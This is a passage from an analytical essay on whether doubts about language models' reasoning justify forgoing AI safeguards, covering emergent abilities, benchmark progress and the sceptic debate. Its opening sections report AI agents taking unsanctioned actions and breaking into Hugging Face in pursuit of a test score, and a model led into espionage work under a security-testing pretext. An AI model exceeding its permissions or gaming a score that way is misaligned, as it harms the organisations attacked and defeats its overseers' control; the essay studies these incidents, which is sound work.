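In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) is far more alarmed than LeCun. Writing for herself and not for the other investigators, she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The scale of the cooperation surprised many people who follow the field, and it makes some older assurances look complacent. But the agents stayed focused on a test score, and the investigators did not examine whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Their report is good evidence of a serious failure of control, but it doesn't establish Cotra's estimate of how close a takeover is or justify LeCun's having "zero concerns" about such incidents.

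### How often agents exceed their instructions

The Hugging Face investigation can't show how common this behaviour is, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. An August 2026 report from the British AI Security Institute is more useful because it gives the total number of runs. During cyber testing, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 4.5 to 14 per cent.

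That rate would be tolerable in a chatbot that sometimes gives an irrelevant answer. It is more serious in an agent with access to real computers, because a company that ran 1,000 such tests could expect the agent to do something unauthorized in about 80 of them. The figure comes from one set of tests and may not apply to ordinary office work, where tasks are usually possible and agents have no reason to attack anything. An unauthorized action may also cause no damage.

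The institute's results make it less likely that the problem is limited to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. LeCun could reply that many organisations build poor sandboxes. The evidence is consistent with that, but also with current training methods producing a tendency toward this behaviour in many models. The two explanations call for different long-term research, but either one gives a company reason to improve its sandboxes.

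### When a person supplies the intent

Premise 2 is weakest when a person wants to do harm. That person can choose the goal, divide the work into manageable parts and correct mistakes, so the model needs only the skills that the person lacks or is slow at using.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign of this kind. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each operation. The group made important decisions, including the choice of targets and purpose. Nothing in the report suggests that Claude wanted the information, and the operators had presented the work to it as legitimate security testing.

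Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Claude, but its account also contains evidence that supports capability sceptics. Claude's output sometimes included invented login details or public information labelled as secret, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the group could check the output and discard what was false, so the errors reduced the harm without preventing it.

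If the human operators count as part of the system, the system has higher-level capabilities, because people can reason and plan. This would defend premise 2 but make premise 3 irrelevant, since the operators can supply whatever planning the model lacks. If the system is the model alone, the espionage campaign is a counterexample to premise 2 unless Claude itself has higher-level capabilities.

People can also use AI's persuasive ability to cause harm. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A fraudster or propagandist could use that ability whether or not the model understood the people it was addressing.

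Bonial and colleagues' account suggests that persuading an expert's audience doesn't require a higher-level capability. A good persuader has to anticipate objections, but a model could do this by extrapolating from the enormous number of arguments and replies in its training data. The experiments measured the effect on people, which is the same whether the model has a higher-level capability or is extrapolating. They don't show that AI could swing an election or cause a war, because a donation to charity is very different from a catastrophe, and a real campaign has to get people's attention and compete with opponents who may be using the same tools.

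### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Premises 2 and 3 cannot both be true of harm like the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents did cause. Either the agents had higher-level capabilities, and premise 3 is false, or a system can cause such harm without them, and premise 2 is false. This conclusion uses the original argument's definitions and doesn't require settling what reasoning is.

A sceptic can't use a demanding definition of planning to show that models lack it and a looser one to show that harm requires it. Someone who counts several days of coordinated work as planning will probably give up premise 3, at least for agents. Someone who thinks planning requires understanding, or intentions of one's own, can keep premise 3 but must admit that a system may break into a company without planning, and so give up the premise that harm requires it.

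The result covers only harms roughly like those that have already occurred. Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the damage fell well short of what Clymer and colleagues count as a catastrophe. The espionage campaign did not reach that level either. Premise 2 could therefore still be true of catastrophes. An attack that wrecked a power grid might have to continue for weeks while defenders fought back, whereas Hugging Face ended the intrusion within days by shutting off access. A biological attack would also require laboratory work, which in the 2025 trial remained difficult for novices even with a model's help.

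Among possible catastrophes, the incidents are most relevant to cyberattacks, where a more damaging attack might use the same abilities against a more important target. An intruder who reaches a hospital's systems instead of a software company's can do much greater harm without planning any better. The incidents are less relevant to pathogens and barely relevant to a machine that sets out to take power, since in that case intent is part of the harm people fear.

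The incidents also don't show that weak systems are dangerous. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent and capable model. A small model that summarises documents could not have done the same work, even in an equally insecure sandbox. A capability sceptic who said in 2023 that existing models could not break into a well-known technology company on their own was probably right.

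Anyone arguing against LeCun or the Bath and Darmstadt researchers can use these cases to show that a system can do serious damage while experts still disagree about whether it reasons. The cases don't show that capability is irrelevant, because the agents needed considerable skill at programming and finding flaws, and had to keep working for a long time. A sceptic could still argue that catastrophe requires an ability these systems lack, such as keeping an attack going against determined opposition. That argument would justify going without safeguards against catastrophe only for as long as the systems lack that ability.

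## Whether missing abilities stay missing

Today's systems may well be unable to sustain an attack against determined defenders. That supports premise 4 only if they stay unable until a safeguard against such attacks is working, and a law can take years. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if results from smaller models would not have predicted it. If abilities can be emergent in this sense, nobody can promise enough warning to get a safeguard working. Critics of this idea think many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests, which would make progress easier to foresee than it looks.

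### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out this criticism with a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose an answer has L parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. If the scorer gives credit only when every part is right, then

score ≈ pᴸ

For a task with ten steps, small improvements in each step produce a large jump in the score:

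| Chance that each step is right | Steps right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

A model at the top of this table gets most steps right but has about a 55 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who saw a zero would probably conclude that the model could not do the task at all.

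Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong characters instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump in performance became a steady improvement. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they made image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a strict enough metric.

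The same arithmetic works in reverse for the earlier example of three-digit addition, where GPT-3's score rose from 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the chance of getting a digit right rose from about 43 to 93 per cent, a smaller increase but still a large one.

The word "mirage" refers to how suddenly abilities seem to appear. Rescoring changes the shape of the curve but not the models' answers, and a model that gets 80 per cent of sums right can add, however gradually it learned. Gradual progress supports the case for waiting to introduce safeguards, because it gives a legislature time to react, but it doesn't support the claim that the ability won't come. A model whose accuracy per step has risen from 0.80 to 0.90 looks much more likely to reach 0.95 than one that seems stuck at zero.

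Testers also have to measure the individual steps to get this warning. The steps of a sum are obvious, but a tester has to guess which steps matter in an attack on a power grid, and an attacker benefits only from completing the whole attack. One partial solution is to score each part of a dangerous task as well as the full sequence, as the researchers in the 2025 biology trial did.

Some abilities still appear suddenly when models are scored on a finer scale than right or wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer and still found sharp rises on two well-known tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. Niu and colleagues found a similar result for copying strings of tokens. According to Berti and colleagues, a smooth average can also conceal jumps. If developers train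 the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies may acquire an ability while others don't, with few in between. The average rises gradually, but a company that trains one very expensive model gets a single copy, which either has the ability or lacks it.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Forecasting an ability is hardest while every existing model scores no better than guessing, because the scores show no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues got information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a single task. Models too weak to do the task from a prompt could often do it after fine-tuning, and with more examples, even weaker models succeeded.

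They measured a model's general strength by its loss, L, which is its average error in predicting text and gets smaller as models improve. They then described performance on a task as

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear, and A is how steeply the score rises after that. Fine-tuning raises E, so the ability appears in a model with a larger loss. With D fine-tuning examples,

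E(D) = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. Once they had fitted the curve, Snell and colleagues reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave an estimate of how strong a future model would have to be to do the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on four standard benchmarks using OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. In some cases, they could predict where an ability would appear by studying models trained with a quarter of the computing power that the ability required. If developers quadrupled the computing power behind their best models every year, this would give a year's warning. A legislature that needs three years' warning would need a forecast across a 64-fold increase, which nobody has shown how to do.

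The method also requires somebody to have thought of the task and collected examples of it. A developer that already trains its models to attempt dangerous tasks, as Clymer and colleagues recommend for an inability argument, has those examples. It could probably produce a forecast for its next model with little extra work, so the testing that supports premise 3 today would also give some evidence about premise 4.

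Berti and colleagues list other forecasting methods, including having a model repeat a task many times to detect a success rate too low to show up in an ordinary test. They also describe two ways a forecast can mislead. A model's loss usually predicts its performance on particular tasks, but it may not when a task is unlike the training data. And if performance falls on easy questions while rising on hard ones, the average may look flat. So these methods can help predict new abilities, but they are least reliable for the unfamiliar ones that worry people most.

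### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Besides the absence of good forecasts, sceptics cite evidence, published by researchers at Apple in June 2025, that the models of the day had run into a more basic limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

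On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote shorter working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving a model the solution method in the prompt, so that it only had to carry out the steps, made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

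Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger examples of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training. This explanation fits the Bath and Darmstadt account of context-directed extrapolation very well.

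Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude model. He pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people cannot be solved under the rules, yet the researchers had marked models as failing them. He also argued that the models were cutting long answers short rather than failing to reason. When he asked for a short computer program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote one that worked. He ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

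Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about the river puzzles and removed the large ones in a revised version. They noted that models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, where a solution does exist. They did not accept the point about length. A Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and the models had a limit of 64,000. The models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

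Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for each side. They asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the problem, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. In river puzzles that could be solved, however, size alone did not determine difficulty. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

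The formula behind the emergence dispute also explains part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will solve five disks (31 moves) in 73 per cent of attempts, but eight disks in only 8 per cent. If it gets 99.9 per cent of moves right, it will solve eight disks 77 per cent of the time. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a collapse, and a modest improvement in accuracy can remove it. But a steady error rate can't explain everything, because one model went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, and a steady rate gives no reason to expect earlier errors in the larger puzzle.

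What we can infer about danger from the puzzles depends on whether the model has tools. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded them. They compare their test to a mathematics exam, where the teacher knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. This is a sensible way to study reasoning, and the results are fair evidence for premise 3 about early 2025 models without tools. But an agent that can write and run a program can use it to generate the 32,767 moves instead of listing them itself.

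Willison (2025), a developer, saw the paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose failings in language models. It is more than that, because it varied difficulty systematically and identified where performance broke down. But it could not show that the breakdown would last, and its evidence came from models that companies have since replaced several times.

### What happened to earlier limits

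Models have now passed several tests that once seemed to mark the limit of their abilities, most of them after August 2025, when Krishnan declared the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (working out the rule behind puzzles on coloured grids) | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
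| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | Below 1% (every model tested, March 2026) | 62.7%, or 99.9% with better memory settings (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The mathematics figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). They are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had found errors in 42 per cent of the benchmark's problems and reissued the hardest tier with 43 problems instead of 50. The errors can't account for most of the rise, since a model that could solve the other problems would have scored far more than 5 per cent even if all correct answers to the flawed ones were marked wrong.

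ARC-AGI-3's designers built it so that the usual explanations for high scores would not apply. Each environment is a small game that comes with no rules or stated goal, so the player has to work out what to do by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments, while the best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent.

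Some of that gap came from the scoring. On each level, a model that finishes gets

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. As Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, a harsh metric of this kind makes weak performance look like none at all and later progress look more abrupt. But the progress was not just an effect of the metric. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July and solved five environments that no model had solved before.

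Some of the gap also came from the test's settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8 per cent, about 18 times that of the model OpenAI had released three months earlier. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "scandalously bad and scandalously good". It was bad because people reliably score above 90 per cent, and good because it was far above the score of any other general-purpose language model tested by then. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model repeatedly lost what it had worked out. With its reasoning retained and older material summarised, it scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize,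 the organisation behind the test, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everyone and were not designed for the test.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. While playing, it wrote out the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. This is strong evidence that such systems can explore an unfamiliar setting, form a plan and carry it out, at least in a small game, though a sceptic can still deny that this is reasoning in some deeper sense.

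The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is an example of weak elicitation. A developer that relied on the lower score as evidence that the model lacked the ability would have been wrong when it published, even without any later improvement in the model.

This record is biased because the table includes only limits that someone has turned into a score. Researchers design tests like these to be hard for current models but within reach of people, and developers then work on whatever the tests measure. The record is good evidence that a low score on a well-known test is unlikely to last long, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that are difficult to score, such as running a laboratory or a business for a year.

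New models keep arriving. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that it ranks first on a general index of AI performance. The model improved most at finding software flaws, judging whether attackers could use them and writing repairs. The ranking doesn't test any of the claimed limits on language models, but improvement in these skills is relevant to cyberattacks.

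### Why sceptics are not persuaded

Sceptics can reasonably object to the table because developers train towards tests. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder points out that the company could have paid people to label useful moves and recoveries in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for playing that way, without using the actual test games. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

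Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games that developers can't train on directly, gives this suspicion some support. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on one genre of puzzle, although his test can't establish how Anthropic trained the model.

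The release of ARC-AGI-3 brought an even starker case. Researchers had written software to help Opus 4.6 play. With it, the model scored 97.1 per cent on a game the researchers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder attributes the result to strategies that did not transfer. Anyone who had seen only the higher score would have badly overestimated what the system could do.

Sceptics also argue that correcting one mistake doesn't necessarily correct others of the same kind. When a trick question embarrasses a company, its next model usually answers that question correctly, but people then find a variant that it gets wrong. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) surveys research on such errors and distinguishes outright failure from unstable success, in which a model does well until someone rewords the task or changes an irrelevant detail.

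Song and colleagues report that GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Later models, including o1-mini, pass many of these tests, but small changes to them can still cause errors. Models are also sensitive to the order in which they receive information, and when someone updates a fact, the old version interferes with the new one much more than it does in people. Song and colleagues trace some of these biases to human writing in the training data, some to the way models process text in sequence, and some to training on the preferences of biased human raters. Developers can reduce a bias in one setting, but it often returns in another.

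Much of the evidence in the survey comes from models that are now one or more generations old, so it can't establish how common these errors are today. But it does cast doubt on whether a high score on one version of a task will carry over to every other version. Reliability is improving, if companies' own figures are right. PYMNTS reports that on an internal OpenAI test, the error rate fell from 53.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, to 16.7 per cent for its successor, which still got about one answer in six wrong.

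Open-ended research gives sceptics some of their best evidence, because a model can't have memorised an answer that hasn't been published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and the researchers may have been harsh in judging an alternative to their own work. Still, the agents struggled with the research rather than the programming, as a sceptic would have expected.

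All this weakens the inference from a high score to general intelligence, but it has less bearing on whether models are dangerous. If companies can raise a score from under 1 per cent to over 60 in six months by training on the right kind of puzzle, they or someone else could do the same for a dangerous skill, which could cause harm without generalising beyond its own field. An unstable ability can also be useful to an attacker who can reword the request and try again. Song and colleagues list susceptibility to prompts that get round a model's training as one result of unstable moral reasoning, so in this case the persistent failure makes a safeguard inside the model less dependable.

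If abilities come mainly from deliberate training, as the sceptics argue, they should arrive first where developers put their effort and where success is easy to check. Software security meets both conditions much better than making a pathogen does, since no reputable company rewards its models for making pathogens and a computer can't check the result. So a sceptic who accepts that cyber abilities have arrived may reasonably expect biological ones to take longer, but not to stay missing indefinitely.

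### What a present limit says about next year

A test shows only what a system lacks now, and a little arithmetic shows how much more premise 4 needs. Suppose that an ability has a chance h of arriving in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

If a legislature needs three years to act and wants to be 90 per cent sure that the ability won't arrive first, the chance of it arriving in any given year can be no more than about 3.5 per cent. At a yearly chance of 30 per cent, the ability will still be missing after three years in only 34 per cent of cases. If a filter takes a week to install, the chance that the ability arrives during that week is only a little over 1 per cent, even if it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year.

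The recent record makes 3.5 per cent a year hard to defend for an ability that developers are working on and can easily measure. The figure may be defensible for other abilities, and someone could support it by showing that models are far from the threshold on every step of a dangerous task, that fine-tuning hardly helps, and that progress between generations has been slow. The systems that went from 3 to 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 also predict text, so it is not enough to argue that models only predict text.

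Premise 4 would have much stronger support if sceptics named a task now, let developers train for it and use any tools they liked, and models still failed several generations later. It would also gain support if the gap between scores on public and private tests stayed as wide as it was for Opus 5, because that would suggest that success on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to others. A model that did well on its first attempt at a test its developers could not have prepared for would be evidence against the premise, especially in a field where they had made no special effort. If a model gained a dangerous ability through deliberate training, that would also count against premise 4, whatever it implied about general reasoning.

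Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is worth repeating every year, with many more projects and with judges who don't know which results came from a machine. If experts kept rejecting the agents' work while the models' test scores rose, the sceptics would have found a lasting limit. If experts began to accept the work, AI systems could help build their successors, and forecasts based on the pace of human research would underestimate how fast AI improves.

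## Whether dismissing capability weakens the case for oversight

People who expect AI progress to stall may see little reason to prepare for more capable systems. The technology journalist Casey Newton made this complaint about AI sceptics in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. After attending a conference in Berkeley, he divided AI's critics into two camps. Critics outside the industry mostly believed that "AI is fake and sucks", while critics who built or studied the systems believed that it was "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second camp.

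According to Newton, people in the first camp reason that language models only predict, so they can't become superintelligent. They also argue that making the models larger brings diminishing gains, that flaws in the approach make these limits permanent, and that the companies will therefore probably never recover what they have spent. Newton thought that people then concluded, though they rarely said so, that superintelligence won't come soon, if ever, and that language models will fade away like earlier Silicon Valley fads. He called this "a kind of phony comfort", because anyone who believes it has no reason to plan for much more capable systems.

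Some of Newton's evidence has little to do with superintelligence. ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users show only that people found it useful. As an example of harm from generative AI, Newton cited Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who had said that attempts against the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. But that figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how much of the rise came from AI. Newton had stronger evidence that models were improving. GPT-4 correctly answered all the prompts Marcus had published to mock earlier GPT models' mistakes, though Marcus replied that the models often still failed on slight variations. Even so, a security team that planned in December 2024 for models to stay much as they were would have been badly prepared for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

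Newton acknowledged that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought his arguments were "extremely useful" to people who do say it, because the arguments make that belief look academically respectable. Newton also agreed with Marcus that AI needs its own regulator. They disagreed mainly about how Marcus's scepticism affects other people.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus replied the next day, accusing Newton of "thinking that if an AI is stupid (or overrated) it can't be dangerous". He wrote that propagandists can misuse a model that is blind to facts, and that an army might use one that invents things to choose targets. He had always said that AGI would come, just not soon. He also found it odd to accuse sceptics of offering false comfort, because they tend to document risks and criticise people such as LeCun who play them down.

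The accusation fits Newton's subtitle, which sets "fake" against "dangerous", better than it fits his argument. Newton claimed that people who think models are weak will neglect what stronger ones could do. He never claimed that weak models are harmless, so pointing out that they are dangerous too does not answer him. For example, learning to check for invented citations does not better prepare a court for an agent that can break into its records.

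Marcus also objected that Newton held him responsible for the comfort that "unnamed people" might take from misreading his views. Some people do take such comfort, though not necessarily from Marcus. Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI after GPT-5's release is close to what Newton had feared. But Newton didn't show that Marcus's writing had made anyone complacent.

In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus called Newton's concern about superintelligence legitimate and argued that any defence against it "must begin with a realistic appraisal" of the technology and the time available. This principle can be used against sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Marcus himself judged that gains had been shrinking since about 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the test results of 2026. He could answer that he had allowed for improvement from methods other than more data and computing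 power. Someone who relied on his estimate would still have had less time than they expected, although Marcus had told his readers not to rely on it.

### What sceptics doubt, and what follows from it

Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, responded to Newton by classifying the sceptics. Benjamin Riley writes about AI in education and counts himself among them. He described eight groups, plus Marcus, who fits several:

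| Group | What its members doubt or object to |
|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | That language models can reason, form abstractions and solve new problems as people do |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | That fluent language shows understanding |
| Critics of AI art and writing | That imitation can replace human expression |
| Critics of AI in education | That it will keep its promises to schools without displacing students' own thinking |
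| Sociocultural scholars, including Gebru and Bender | That the companies' power serves the public |
| "Neo-Luddite" commentators | That generative AI is a sound business or good for workers |
| The "Princeton School", including Narayanan and Kapoor | That AI is powerful enough to kill everyone |
| Technical sceptics, including Willison | Inflated claims about what the models can do |

Riley thinks only the neo-Luddites come close to believing that AI is fake. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only people from that group. Riley is a friend of Marcus and listed people he knows or reads, so his classification can't show how common the belief that AI is fake is among the public. But it does show that you can't predict what someone wants from government just from their being an AI sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing but doubt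 catastrophe, whereas many of the cognitive scientists doubt the capabilities of language models but believe AGI is achievable by other means.

David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, explains in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* how doubt about a technology can lead people to want more oversight of it. He describes two ways a technology can fail. It may work as intended but on such a scale that it has unexpected results, the kind of failure Newton feared. Or institutions may come to depend on it even though nobody has fixed its flaws.

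Karpf's example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, which sells police departments acoustic sensors for locating gunfire. When the New York Times covered it in 2012, the debate was about privacy and police surveillance, and both sides could assume the system worked. In 2024 the newspaper reported an audit that found it was wasting New York officers' time. A city council that believed the sales pitch in 2012 might have passed privacy rules without asking for a test of accuracy, because only someone who doubted the system's capability would have known to ask for one.

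People who are sceptical about language models' capabilities support very different policies, so it helps to separate what a sceptical claim entails from what its author concludes and what readers do with it. Without premise 2, the claim that language models can't reason entails nothing about safeguards. A reader who stopped at the reassuring lines in the University of Bath's press release would have been more reassured than the research justified. Authors can't prevent every misreading, but they can state their policy conclusion alongside their doubts, as Marcus usually does.

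Critics who carelessly dismiss AI's capabilities can also lose their audience. Danilo Campos, quoted on Willison's blog (2023), argued that people who call AI useless lose all credibility with anyone who has found the tools useful. Users may then ignore the same critics' warnings about bias or fraud. A sceptic who names a specific failure that readers can check avoids this problem. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, another reply to Newton, argues that critics often can't get a hearing until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. If so, journalists who caricature sceptics may also delay oversight.

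### Capability talk as promotion and distraction

Contrary to Newton's claim, some critics believe that talk of extraordinary capability weakens oversight. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) summarises one version of this concern. If people hear that models understand language, they may become overconfident in them, see less need for oversight and use them where they are unsafe.

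The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so, which becomes a reason to build more data centres. The institute adds that if AGI seems inevitable, because one company will build it if another doesn't, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems that already affect their citizens.

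The institute thinks warnings of extinction often have the same effect. They make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them, and they feed the idea of an arms race with China. They also reduce policy to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. AGI talk more generally presents technologists as the main experts on medicine and schools, which makes it harder for nurses and parents to get a say in how AI is used there. As a precedent, the institute describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and it failed to meet even its own goals.

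The arms race is an awkward example, though. The institute links it to increasingly aggressive export controls, which are government restrictions on AI technology. Here, belief in dangerous capabilities led to more state intervention, although these controls do little to protect a patient or a job applicant at home. Whether talk of capability weakens oversight may depend on the kind of oversight.

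In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study every danger at once. Three of the four work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the other is a vice president at Google. They accept that most people who warn of extinction are sincere, and they want some research on it to continue. They also think that rules designed for superintelligence may suit other problems badly. For example, limits on publishing models make sense for preventing a runaway system, but could make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

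They write that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This doesn't follow from attention being limited, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. They need another reason, and they suggest that dealing with today's problems may prevent a later catastrophe. That is plausible for a measure such as an independent audit, but the two concerns hardly compete over a measure that serves both.

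Swoboda and colleagues question whether talk of extinction caused the rise in AI hype and investment. ChatGPT's success could explain both the talk and the rise, because it attracted money and made people worry about where the technology was heading. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less attention to current harms. They accept that warnings could distract people if the warnings were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly played down current harms.

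### Experiments on warnings of catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none.

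Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, those who read the warnings should have rated these harms lower. The table gives the average difference between that group and the control group, along with the P-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values because they were testing many hypotheses.

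| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
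| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

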